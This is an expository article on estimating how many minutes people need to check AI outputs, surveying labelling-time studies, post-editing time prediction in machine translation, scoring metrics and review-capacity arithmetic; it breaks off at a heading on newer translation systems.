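# Predicting How Long a Person Will Need to Check an AI Output, and Using the Prediction to Allocate Review

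## What does it mean to predict the cost of checking an AI output?

Predicting the cost of checking an AI output means estimating, before anyone opens it, how many minutes a person will need to decide whether it is acceptable. AI systems produce text, code and analyses much faster than people can read them, and some outputs take far longer to check than others. An estimate would help reviewers decide how to divide their time.

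Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check thirty outputs. Twenty-four would take a minute each and six would take twenty minutes each, so checking everything would take 144 minutes. If the reviewer checks them in order, the hour runs out after roughly a dozen outputs, and nobody knows how many slow ones remain. A reviewer who knew the times in advance could choose to check all the quick outputs and one slow one, twenty quick and two slow, or just three slow. Which option is best depends on more than time, but the reviewer can't identify these options without time estimates.

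### From timed work to a review plan

Usually, someone records how long people take to check a sample of AI outputs and describes each output by features that a computer can measure before the check. They then use these records to fit a cost model, which predicts how long a person will need to check an output. The model's estimates for new outputs help determine which ones people check and how closely.

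Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, went through all four steps with head scans. They measured labelling time, meaning the time a specialist takes to give an item the markup used to train a model. Here the markup was an outline of every area of bleeding, and the times spanned three orders of magnitude. The team fitted its cost model to 61 timed scans with two features, the total length of the outlines (B) and the number of separate bleeding regions (M):

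log t = α log B + β log M + γ

Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the outline length multiplies the predicted time by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. A new scan has no human outline yet, so the team computed both features from the area of bleeding predicted by the neural network. Finally, they gave each scan a value (how uncertain the networks were about it) and a weight (its predicted labelling time), and used a program to find the set with the highest total value whose predicted times fitted within 100 hours. The actual total labelling time was within 10% of the estimate. This is a good result for planning, but it is weaker evidence that the model could identify a particular slow scan, because overestimates on some scans can cancel underestimates on others.

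This use of a cost model belongs to active learning, in which the model being trained chooses the items that people should label next. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* that the simplest version is uncertainty sampling, in which the model selects the items whose labels it is least sure of. Traditional methods assume that every label costs the same. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) points out that this is risky because these methods tend to pick difficult and ambiguous items, which may also take people longer to label.

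Reviewing finished outputs calls for triage instead, which means sorting them into those to accept, check briefly or check in detail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents. Automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. These criteria don't include review time. Under the same framework, however, organisations also set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each risk tier, which seems hard to do without some idea of how long the items take to review.

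The early steps, measuring review time and choosing features to predict it, are often the weak ones. Few organisations record how many minutes reviewers spend, so researchers often use a proxy for effort, such as the number of comments on a code change or the hours until someone merged it. A change that waited two days may have had only ten minutes of review. Choosing features is no easier. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, suggests counting things that require no judgement of content, such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application, and fitting weights to recorded review times. Naito also reports that nobody has yet validated such a composite score against real review time in patent examination, court filings or peer review.

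### Time, error and harm

How long an output takes to check is different from how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do if it got through. An output can be high on one of these and low on the others. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that in research work, a short answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. In software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that the size of a code change is not the same as its risk. For example, a one-line edit to a login check can do more damage than a thousand lines of new test data.

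*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough figure for each quantity. Professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by human experts. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable and 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Monitoring software recorded the assessment times, while experts reported their own task times, which other experts checked. Graders preferred the work of GPT-5, a 2025 model, to the human's in 39% of comparisons. Further experts rated the losing deliverables, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". The most common rating was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's.

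The team used the first two quantities to estimate how much time the model saves. If an expert reviews every deliverable and redoes the 61% that fall short, a task takes about 4.5 minutes of model time, 109 minutes of review and, on average, 246 minutes of redoing. The total is 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working without the model, which is 1.12 times as fast. The calculation does not use the third quantity, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

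There is a further complication, which is that the time a sensible person spends checking depends on the other two quantities. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out in a simple model. An output contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only when q exceeds κ/(c − R), and above that threshold the best checking time is

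V = κ × ln(q ÷ [κ/(c − R)])

Suppose an output has a 10% chance of error, κ is 5 minutes and R is 10. If a missed error would lose 600 minutes, the output is worth checking for about 12 minutes. If a missed error would lose 60 minutes, the output isn't worth checking at all, even though it is just as difficult.

The formula depends on assumptions about how people search for errors, and Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. The AI reviewers checked more when told that errors were more common, but they switched from checking nothing to checking everything instead of adjusting gradually. Still, a log of checking times seems to reflect what reviewers believed about the error rate and the stakes, as well as how hard the outputs were to check. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can spend about 12 minutes less on each task and let ten times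 as many errors through. A model trained on that reviewer's log could predict the times very accurately, but they would be the wrong times to use for planning. Logs kept under heavy time pressure may have the same problem.

### Checking, correcting and labelling

Checking time is the time a person takes to decide whether an output is acceptable. Correction time, called post-editing time in machine translation research, also includes the time spent making the output acceptable. Labelling time is usually the time a person takes to produce an answer without an existing output. Studies of all three are relevant to predicting checking time, but there is no fixed rate for converting results from one measure to another.

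The clearest comparison comes from drawing boxes around objects in photographs. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016), five people said yes or no to boxes that a program had drawn. Each answer took 1.6 seconds on average, whereas drawing a box by hand takes 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control, so checking was at least sixteen times as fast. But *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) cites median times of 25.5 seconds for drawing a box and 9.0 for verifying it, from another protocol designed for high-quality boxes. There, drawing took less than three times as long as checking. Different standards probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, because the yes-or-no checkers had to accept any box that overlapped the true one by half. In GDPval, doing the work took just under four times as long as reviewing it.

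The items that take longest may also differ between the three kinds of work. In the yes-or-no study, boxes near the borderline took 2.2 seconds, well above the average. A box that misses the dog entirely is quick to reject, but it is among the slowest to correct because it has to be redrawn. A model trained on correction times might therefore allocate review time to outputs that anyone could quickly reject. The effect of quantity is more likely to carry over, because a person who must read every sentence needs longer for more sentences, whether judging or fixing them.

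### When the work fits the hours

Reviewers can fully check every output only if the number of outputs times the minutes each one needs is no more than the reviewer minutes available. Naito writes this as V × L ≤ C. For example, 200 outputs a day at an average of 6 minutes each take 1,200 minutes, which is exactly what three reviewers have if each can give 400 minutes of careful attention. At 300 outputs they are 600 minutes short, so either some outputs go unread or each gets 4 minutes instead of 6. Jarmak notes that if every output gets the same depth of review, the burden grows in proportion to volume.

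The average checking time is enough to test this condition over a long period, but a reviewer can still run out of time on a given day. Suppose nine outputs in ten take 1 minute to check and one in ten takes 20, for an average of 2.9 minutes. A batch of thirty then takes 87 minutes on average, but a reviewer with 90 minutes can finish only if the batch contains three slow outputs or fewer. If slow outputs occur at random, about 35% of batches contain four or more and take at least 106 minutes. Giving every output an equal 3 minutes does not solve the problem, because the reviewer would waste 2 minutes on each quick output and stop 17 minutes short on each slow one.

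Unequal times also lengthen the queue, even when there is capacity to spare. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI work: at a given load, the average wait is proportional to the average of the *squared* handling times, so a few very long items count heavily. If 15 outputs an hour arrive at random and each takes exactly 2.9 minutes, an output waits just under 4 minutes on average before anyone starts on it. With the mixture of 1-minute and 20-minute outputs the wait is almost 19 minutes. The reviewer is busy for the same 43.5 minutes of each hour in both cases. (Waiting is no part of checking time, but it is often what an organisation notices first.)

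### How to score a prediction

Studies of models that predict checking time report accuracy in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model has predicted the checking times of five outputs.

| Output | Actual minutes | Predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 14 | 8 |
| E | 20 | 18 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors, in minutes. The errors here are 2, 0, 6, 6 and 2, so the mean is 3.2. Whether that is good depends on how well a simple guess would do. Guessing the average, 8 minutes, for every output would give a mean error of 7.2. Guessing the middle value, 3 minutes, would give 6.2, even though it predicts that E takes no longer to check than C.

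Correlation measures how closely predicted and actual times rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and here it is 0.86. R squared, the share of variance explained, compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. The model's squared errors add up to 80, and those from predicting the average add up to 290, so R squared is 1 − 80/290, or 0.72. A value of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and on new data the value can fall below 0.

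AUC (area under the curve) measures only how well the predictions rank the items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen slow item has a higher predicted time than a randomly chosen quick one. If "slow" means taking more than ten minutes to check, D and E are slow and the other three are quick, which gives six pairs of one slow and one quick item. The model orders five pairs correctly but places C above D, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

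If the model had doubled all its predictions, the correlation and the AUC would be the same, but the mean absolute error would rise to 8.0 minutes, worse than guessing the average every time. A reviewer could still use such a model to choose which outputs to set aside for a long look, but not to estimate how many outputs would fit into an hour. Models fitted to the logarithm of time, like the one for head scans, need similar caution. On that scale, predicting 2 minutes for a 1-minute output is as bad as predicting 40 for a 20-minute one, even though the first error puts a review plan out by 1 minute and the second by 20.

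## How much does human labelling time vary, and can it be predicted?

Labelling time varies widely between items, even within a single task. Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, recorded how long people took to label four datasets. The labellers marked names and other entities in 1,984 news articles, classed 850 sentences as speculative or definite, picked out the details in 250 email signatures, and labelled 1,500 images for an image-search task. A news article took 492 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 594 seconds, and a sentence took 7.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6.1 seconds.

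No article can take less than zero seconds, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that a minority of articles took a very long time. The total time for a large batch can still be estimated without a model of labelling time. Forty articles drawn at random would take about 5.5 hours, with a standard deviation of about one hour. The average is a poor guide for a single article, because the standard deviation is almost ten minutes and the average is only eight.

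The same long tail appears in a much more tightly controlled experiment. In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn had two linguistics students mark the names of people, organisations and places in news reports about plane crashes. The students worked through blocks of 500 noun phrases or 100 sentences without breaks and used keyboard shortcuts, so that the recorded times mostly reflected the decisions themselves. In one block of noun phrases, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase, but individual phrases took from 0.54 to 10.2 seconds. Only 23% of the noun phrases contained a name, which probably explains why most decisions were quick.

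The two students also tended to slow down in the same blocks, averaging about 6 seconds per sentence in some and about 4.5 in others. Where both were slow, their labels also agreed less well with the reference labels. Part of the labelling time therefore seems to depend on the item itself, which is necessary for predicting time from the item.

### Jitter, pauses and practice

A recorded time also includes delays unrelated to the item. Settles and colleagues divide this noise into jitter, which is small variation caused by things like tiredness or a slow computer, and pauses, which are large interruptions such as a phone call.

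Long pauses lower the measured accuracy of a labelling-time model far more than small random variations do. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.587 with the labelling times for a set of sentences, and those times have a standard deviation of 6.1 seconds. If one sentence in a hundred, at random, also includes a five-minute pause, the standard deviation rises to about 30 seconds and the correlation falls to about 0.12, although the model predicts labelling time without the pauses as well as it did before.

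Research teams handle pauses differently. Tomanek and Hahn allowed no breaks within a block. Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009), in *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment*, gave labellers a button that stopped the clock. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) keeps every recorded time, including outliers, and describes its figures as approximate. People in that study spent an average of between 6.29 and 11.59 seconds on each box around an object. The logs don't separate time spent drawing new boxes, correcting existing ones and accepting them unchanged, so they can't be used to learn how long checking alone takes.

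People also get faster as they learn a task. Settles and colleagues saw labellers speed up over their early items. In the study of names in news reports, one student sped up slightly over the first nine blocks of noun phrases (about 4,500 in total). The other didn't, and neither sped up on the sentences they labelled afterwards. A model of labelling time fitted to someone's first day is therefore likely to overestimate later times, unless the team discards some practice items first.

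### What the item reveals in advance

Instead of measuring labelling time, researchers have often assumed that it is proportional to something easy to count. Arora and colleagues list examples including seconds of voicemail, words, brackets added to a sentence diagram, and clicks needed to correct a name. They object that a short sentence with many embedded clauses may take longer to label than a longer, simpler one.

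Settles and colleagues tested how much better a model can predict labelling time than length alone can. The model's features for text included the number of characters, the number of entities and the percentage of characters that are neither letters nor digits. They compared the model's predictions with length by how strongly each correlated with actual labelling times.

| Collection | Length alone | All features |
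|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.291 | 0.626 |
| Sentences | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| Email signatures | 0.455 | 0.852 |
| Images | not applicable | near zero |

The extra features added almost nothing for sentences but made a large difference for news articles and signatures, perhaps because annotators there mostly mark individual details, and a long article may contain few of them. The result for signatures is the best in this literature, but signatures are short, dense texts with a fairly fixed format, and most AI outputs that people need to check are more like the articles.

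The model for articles also leaves most of the variation unexplained, since a correlation of 0.626 means that it explains about 39% of the variance. If its predictions are otherwise well calibrated, their typical error is about 463 seconds (nearly eight minutes), compared with 594 seconds for always guessing the average. The predictions would help to rank articles from quick to slow, but they would still be imprecise for individual articles.

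Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, timed a task that is closer to checking. A program had already tagged each word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on), and people corrected the tags over the web. According to Arora and colleagues, about thirty people each worked through 36 items. The team considered about 13 descriptive variables but kept only two in its cost model, the number of words and the number of tags that needed correction. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give the fitted equation, which in seconds is

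time = 3.795 × words + 5.387 × corrections + 12.57

For a 25-word sentence with one wrong tag, the equation gives about 113 seconds. Of that, 95 seconds come from the number of words and about 5 from the correction. The remaining 12.57 seconds are the same for every sentence. People seem to have spent most of their time in this task reading and judging the tags, and very little fixing them. That makes the study more relevant to checking time than most labelling studies, although it dealt with single sentences and a narrow question.

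Nobody knows the number of corrections before the work starts. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of words by the program's error rate, and Haertel and colleagues use an estimate of this kind. But they apply the same rate to every sentence at a given stage of training, so the prediction at that stage depends only on length. A better prediction would require estimating which sentences the program had probably tagged wrongly.

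The equation explains 18.1% of the variance in the recorded times, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Arora and colleagues quote 0.181 as the correlation, which understates the fit. The fit is loose partly because the equation has no term for the labeller. Ringger's team noticed that native speakers of English were faster but left this out because they expected their future labellers to have a similar mix of backgrounds.

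Length can be an even weaker guide when software does part of the labelling. *FOCAL* (Kokilepersaud, Logan and colleagues, 2023) reports the hours that people spent on labelling and quality assurance for each of 126 traffic videos. The labellers drew boxes around objects in some frames, and a tool filled in the boxes for the frames between. Total time correlated only weakly with the number of frames (0.21), the number of objects (0.31), how badly objects hid one another (0.25) and the amount of motion (0.21). A long video of steadily moving traffic may need less human work than a short one in which pedestrians keep disappearing behind cars.

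These figures might be better on other data, because Kokilepersaud and colleagues deliberately chose videos of fairly similar length, and a feature that hardly varies cannot explain much. They also tested each feature separately, so a model that combined them might do better. Among the 20 videos that took longest to label, labelling time correlated negatively with video length (−0.27) and number of objects (−0.37). With so few videos this could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that simple counts can distinguish videos that take a long time to label from those that take a very long time.

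The models for text are also old. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* cites four studies, all from 2008 or 2009, that fitted linear models to predict the real cost of labelling. A current language model could estimate much more about a text than its length and punctuation, such as how many separate claims it makes, so better predictions may now be possible than these results suggest.

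### Borrowing features from the AI's own answer

Some of the best predictors of labelling time describe the finished label, which doesn't exist yet when the prediction is made. For example, the number of entities in an article is unknown until someone has marked them. Settles and colleagues instead used predictions from the task model, the model they were collecting labels to train. The task model's predictions of where the entities were became features in the model that predicted labelling time.

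The outline length and region count used to predict labelling time for head scans also come from the network's own output. Kuo and colleagues tried using the network's internal features in the regression too, but the predictions were less stable. This isn't surprising, since they had only 61 timed scans, and a regression on two features clearly related to the work is easier to fit with so few examples than one on hundreds of abstract features.

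Kuo and colleagues treated the whole scan as the unit of work, even though their network processes small patches of an image. A radiologist asked to label only the most informative patches would still have to retrieve and look through the whole scan. Someone who checks one paragraph of an AI-written report may similarly have to read the rest first. A model that predicts the time for each paragraph separately and adds up the predictions would then miss the time spent reading the rest, or count it several times.

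Borrowed features are especially practical for reviewing AI outputs, because the output already exists and the reviewer's software can count its claims, citations or changed lines with very little computation. However, the AI's mistakes can carry over into the time estimate. If the network misses an area of bleeding, the predicted outline is too short and so is the predicted time. A serious omission could therefore make an output look quicker to check.

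The test on new scans doesn't show how often this happened, because Kuo and colleagues don't report the prediction error for individual scans. The program selected 230 scans for its 100-hour budget. A neuroradiologist found bleeding to label in 64 of them and none in 115, and the team excluded the other 51 as postsurgical or no longer acute. It would be useful to know whether the model predicted short labelling times for the 115 scans with nothing to outline.

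### Predicting time from pictures

Settles and colleagues could predict almost nothing about the time people spent on images, but a year later Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman concluded in *What's It Going to Cost You?* that a model can reliably predict how long people need to annotate an image. They had observed that people can roughly judge at a glance how hard an image will be to label. According to lecture slides by Grauman (2013), the team collected about 50 timed responses for each training image from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and trained a regression to predict the times from features of the image.

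Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017) predicted how long people take to solve a visual search task, in which they look for something in a photograph. This is more like checking than like drawing outlines, because the person only has to look and answer. Features from neural networks trained to recognise images gave better predictions than image properties that a person could name. So the near-zero result from 2008 probably reflects the features and task used, and isn't good evidence that the effort an image requires is unpredictable.

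Instead of predicting seconds, it may also be enough to predict whether a brief check of an AI output will suffice, which is often the decision a reviewer has to make. Jain and Grauman (2013), in *Predicting Sufficient Annotation Strength for Interactive Foreground Segmentation*, made a similar prediction for images: which kind of human input a program would need to separate an object from its background. A quick box is enough for some images, while others need a slower freehand outline.

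### Labellers the model has never seen

Settles and colleagues trained and tested their cost models on times from the same labellers. An organisation that hires a new reviewer has no such records for that person, so Arora and colleagues tested the harder case of predicting times for new labellers. They divided 20 students and instructors into five groups of four, and each group labelled 25 film reviews. The labellers decided whether each review was positive or negative and highlighted rationales, the passages that supported their decision. Labelling a review took 165 seconds on average. The team trained the cost model on four groups at a time and tested it on the fifth, whose members and film reviews were new to the model.

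The table gives the main results. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it weights large errors more heavily than mean absolute error does.

| Features | Correlation | Root mean square error (seconds) | Known before labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.357 | 105 | Yes |
| Length and native-speaker status | 0.397 | 110 | Yes |
| Length and number of rationales | 0.553 | 90 | No |
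| All three | 0.626 | 88 | No |

The best model uses the number of rationales, which nobody knows until the work is under way, so the relevant correlation for deciding in advance which reviews to hand out is about 0.4. A program could try to predict the number of rationales, as Settles and colleagues did with the number of entities, but the correlation would probably fall between 0.4 and 0.63.

In the model with all three features, each rationale adds about 17 seconds and each thousand characters adds about 21 seconds. Finding a rationale takes thought as well as a mouse movement, and Arora and colleagues suspect that the thought matters more. They also found some reviews of very different lengths that had the same number of rationales and took similar times to label. They suggest that labellers may have skimmed the rest of a review once they had found enough evidence. People who check AI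 outputs may do something similar. If one serious error is enough to reject a report, a reviewer can stop reading after finding one, so a long report with a serious error near the start could take less time to check than a short report without one.

Two measures of reading difficulty, average sentence length and the percentage of very common words, had correlations close to zero with labelling time. The number of strongly opinionated words correlated with it about as strongly as review length (0.337), but mainly because longer reviews contain more of them.

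In every group that included native speakers, they were faster on average than the others. Adding native-speaker status to length as a predictor raised the correlation slightly but also raised the error from 105 to 110 seconds, and both changes could be due to chance. Status was measured on a scale with only three levels, and people at the two lower levels didn't differ reliably in speed. Arora and colleagues suggest that education and reading ability might be better predictors, but they didn't test them.

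Their model also depends on the software that the labellers used. Adding a rationale took one mouse movement and two clicks, and a redesigned screen could make it faster. The team would then have to collect new times or include features of the interface in the model. The same applies to any organisation that fits a model of its reviewers' times and later gives them a better tool.

### The noise ceiling

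Two people often take different times over the same item, which limits how well any model can predict labelling time from the item alone. In the film review study, the times of two labellers in the same group correlated at 0.39 on average, and the group averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. The derivation below uses a standard model of measurement noise and does not come from any of the studies above.

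Suppose each recorded time is the sum of a part that depends only on the item, with variance S, and a random part, with variance N. Assume that the random part is unrelated to the item, that it is independent from one labeller to another, and that both labellers are equally noisy. The two labellers' times then have only the item's part in common, so their correlation is

r = S / (S + N)

The best possible predictor that sees only the item would know the item's part exactly. Its correlation with one labeller's times would be

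S / √(S × (S + N)) = √(S / (S + N)) = √r

An item-only model can explain at most a share r of the variance in labelling time. If r is 0.3, that limit is 30% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. A model with a correlation of 0.5 would then be close to the best possible for an item-only model, although it would explain only a quarter of the variance.

Averaging several people's times cancels some of the noise. For the average of k labellers, the random part has variance N/k, and the ceiling becomes

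√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

If r is 0.3, the highest correlation a prediction can reach is 0.75 with three labellers and 0.98 with 50, the number in the data Grauman describes. Predicting the average of many people's times can therefore give a much higher correlation than predicting one person's time, even if the features are no better. The single-person figure is the relevant one for planning one reviewer's afternoon.

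In the film review study, an r of 0.39 gives a ceiling of about 0.62 for models that use only information about the item. Length alone reached 0.357, a little over half of that. The model with all three features scored 0.626, but the ceiling doesn't apply to it because it also used some information about the labeller and the number of rationales that labeller had marked.

The ceiling for a single model that serves all the labellers is probably lower than 0.62, because the correlation between two people isn't affected by differences in their overall speed. If one person takes twice as long as the other on every item, the correlation is still 1, but a model that predicts the same time for both will be wrong about at least one of them. If differences in overall speed added as much variance as differences between items, the ceiling in this example would fall to about 0.53. Recording each person's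 average speed would remove most of that loss, and it doesn't require any understanding of the items.

Other departures from the assumptions can make the estimate too high or too low. If a computer slows down for everyone on the same items, r and the apparent ceiling both rise, although the items themselves are no more predictable. Pauses reduce r, so a team that records them badly will get a ceiling that is too low. Some apparent noise may also be a stable difference between people. A former nurse may be quick with medical texts and slow with legal ones, and a model could learn this from the nurse's own records. Models trained and tested on the same person, like those of Settles and colleagues, can therefore exceed the item-only ceiling.

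Before building a model to predict checking time, an organisation could estimate the ceiling on the correlation between predicted and actual times by having two people check the same outputs and recording both times. It would need a fair number of outputs to estimate this precisely. If the two people's times for 50 outputs correlated at 0.39, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.60, which puts the ceiling (its square root) between 0.35 and 0.78. With 200 outputs, the range for the ceiling narrows to about 0.52 to 0.71.

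## Can the time to correct machine-written text be predicted?

Machine translation is the longest-running test of whether a model can predict correction time. Translators have corrected machine output, a task they call post-editing, for about as long as working translation systems have existed. In the foreword to *AMTA 2012 Workshop on Post-Editing Technology and Practice*, O'Brien, Simard and Specia (2012) suggest that it may be the oldest form of cooperation between people and machines in translation. Post-editing is also easy to time, because translators work sentence by sentence and software can log the seconds spent on each. By 2012, one public database held 456 recorded sessions, 129 of them post-editing, and most included keystrokes and eye movements.

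Correction time is all checking time when a translator reads a sentence and leaves it unchanged, but it may be mostly repair time when the translator rewrites half the sentence.

### The contests of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 an annual translation workshop added correction time to its contest in quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) reports that the data came from a field trial in which five translators corrected Spanish translations of 22 English news articles, giving 1,087 timed segments, most of them single sentences. The translations came from Moses, a statistical system of the kind that neural translation later replaced. The competing teams received the times for 803 segments and had to predict the other 284. They also knew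 who had corrected each segment and where it stood in the article, so a model could allow for a slow translator. The 2014 contest had 650 training sentences and 208 test sentences.

In *One-parameter models for sentence-level post-editing effort estimation*, Forcada, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2017) later compared the entries in both contests with very simple methods. The table gives the mean absolute error in seconds and the correlation between predicted and actual times.

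| Method | Error, 2013 | Correlation, 2013 | Error, 2014 | Correlation, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 68.1 | none | 21.93 | none |
| Copy the time of the most similar past sentence | 62.5 | 0.41 | 21.53 | 0.37 |
| Length of the translation | 52.0 | 0.57 | 18.55 | 0.58 |
| Organisers' baseline with 17 features | 51.9 | 0.61 | 21.49 | 0.54 |
| Language model score of the translation | 48.8 | 0.65 | 18.38 | 0.57 |
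| Contest entry with the lowest error | 47.5 | 0.65 | 16.77 | 0.63 |

The best entry reduced the error by 30% in 2013 and by 24% in 2014, compared with always guessing the average. The 2014 errors are smaller mainly because the times in that dataset varied less, so they don't show that prediction improved. Forcada and colleagues report only the error from guessing the average. Guessing the median would probably have given a lower error, so the reductions look slightly better than they should.

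They describe the correlations as levelling off at around 0.65, which leaves about 58% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance can't be predicted from the sentence alone, because two translators take different times to correct the same sentence. More elaborate methods didn't reliably help. The 2013 winners built three other English–Spanish systems and used their translations to judge the one that the translator would correct. Another team considered up to 65,000 features, but its error of 55.8 seconds was worse than that of the baseline, which used 17 features.

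The entries did better at ranking. Bojar and colleagues also report Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the actual times. The highest value was 0.76. If the ranks are related as they would be in normally distributed data, a model with that score picks the slower of two random sentences about 78% of the time. That would be useful for triage, although many of those pairs are probably easy because one sentence is much longer than the other.

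### Why length does so well

The length model has a single parameter:

predicted time = a × length

Here *a* is a number of seconds per word or per character, and Forcada and colleagues chose the value that gave the smallest mean absolute error on the training sentences. For 2013 it was 3.226 seconds per word of machine-translated Spanish, so the model predicts 81 seconds for a 25-word sentence. The average error was 52 seconds, almost exactly that of the baseline with 17 features. For 2014, counting characters worked slightly better than counting words, with *a* at 0.281 seconds per character.

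Predicting from length alone achieved 78% of the best entry's improvement over guessing the average in 2013, and 66% in 2014. It did less well against the other entries in 2014, most of which beat it. The 2014 baseline's poor result is misleading, because the organisers searched a range of settings that was too narrow or otherwise unsuitable. With the 2013 ranges, the baseline's error falls from 21.49 to 17.65 seconds, which is lower than that of any of the one-parameter models.

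Forcada and colleagues think length predicted correction time well because a single system had produced all the translations in each dataset. If quality is fairly even, each word needs about the same amount of correction, so the number of words determines most of the time. They would expect clearly worse predictions if the translations came from two systems of very different quality, because the model predicts the same time for any two translations of the same length. It also predicts a short time for a translation that breaks off halfway, although the translator has to supply the missing half. Time estimates for head scans had a similar weakness, since a scan looked quicker to label when the network missed an area of bleeding.

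*Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* (Koponen, Aziz and colleagues, 2012) gives an idea of how much a mixture of systems would matter. In its experiment, eight people corrected English–Spanish translations from eight systems, chosen from different levels of an official quality ranking. The average correction time ranged from 3.06 seconds per word for the best system to 4.26 for the worst. A single rate halfway between them would be about 20% too high for the best system and 14% too low for the worst. These errors are small compared with those the length model makes on individual sentences.

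The rate doesn't carry over well from one setting to another. In the 2014 data it was 1.519 seconds per word, less than half the 2013 figure, so planning the 2014 work with the 2013 rate would have meant setting aside about twice the time needed. The translators, texts and systems may all have contributed. AI outputs in a typical organisation are probably more varied than news sentences from one system, and a word of legal analysis is likely to take longer to check than a word of a meeting summary. A separate rate for each kind of output would be a sensible starting point.

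### What a little more information adds

The best of the simple methods in 2013 used a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is. Forcada and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of the translation's probability by a fitted constant. Every extra word lowers the probability, so this score still reflects length. But rare words and odd combinations lower the probability more than common ones do. The method had a lower error than all but two of the contest entries.

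This success may not carry over to other data. The team had trained its language model on the same texts as the translation system, so the score partly measured how closely the material resembled the system's training data. In 2014 the translation systems had different training data, and the language model's advantage over length shrank to less than 0.2 seconds. The score also can't detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, which is a serious limitation for checking current AI outputs because they are usually fluent whether or not they are right.

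Forcada and colleagues also predicted the correction time for each sentence as a weighted average of the times for past sentences. A past sentence's weight falls exponentially with its edit distance from the new one, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one into the other. This was their best method on the 2014 data, with an error of 17.69 seconds. Length may again explain part of its success, because two sentences of very different lengths always have a large edit distance.

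Combining these methods should help if they capture different things. The team tried all 63 combinations of six features, four based on length and two on language models. Using all six gave errors of 48.8 and 18.39 seconds, almost the same as the language model score alone. Adding simple features linearly seems to stop helping very quickly, though a more flexible formula might do better.

### Getting the total right

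One 2013 entry had a correlation of 0.58, about the same as length. But its predictions were far too short, so its error of 70.6 seconds was worse than guessing the average. Forcada and colleagues found that multiplying every prediction by 1.804 would have reduced the error to 54.4 seconds.

The 2014 entries instead predicted times that were too long, and shortening their predictions by between 4% and 24% reduces the error of every entry. The error of the entry with the highest correlation (0.66) would have fallen from 17.48 seconds to 15.76, below the winner's official score. These adjustments rely on the test times, which nobody has in advance, but Forcada and colleagues expect that a factor learned from the training sentences would also have helped.

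However, the factor that gives the smallest mean absolute error may be the wrong one for planning. Suppose again that nine outputs in ten take 1 minute and one in ten takes 20. Predicting 1 minute for every output gives the smallest mean absolute error of any constant guess, but the predicted total for thirty outputs is 30 minutes, while the expected total is 87. An organisation that needs to know how many hours to book should therefore compare predicted and actual totals on recent work, and adjust its predictions until the totals match.

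Forcada and colleagues tested how well the predictions work for planning by drawing random jobs of 100 sentences and adding up the predicted times. For 2013, predicted and actual totals correlated at 0.867 for the winning entry and 0.856 for predictions based on length. For 2014, the correlations were 0.860 and 0.827. They conclude that simple predictors could replace complex ones with very little loss in budgeting accuracy.

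The comparison between methods is informative, but the high correlations are puzzling. Errors partly cancel in a large job, but so do the differences between quick and slow sentences. For random jobs of equal size, the correlation between predicted and actual totals should in theory be the same as for single sentences, about 0.65, and Forcada and colleagues don't explain why theirs is higher. A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted totals are too high or too low. Real jobs differ in length and difficulty much more than random samples do, so predictions may well be more useful for them, but this simulation doesn't test that.

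### Newer translation systems

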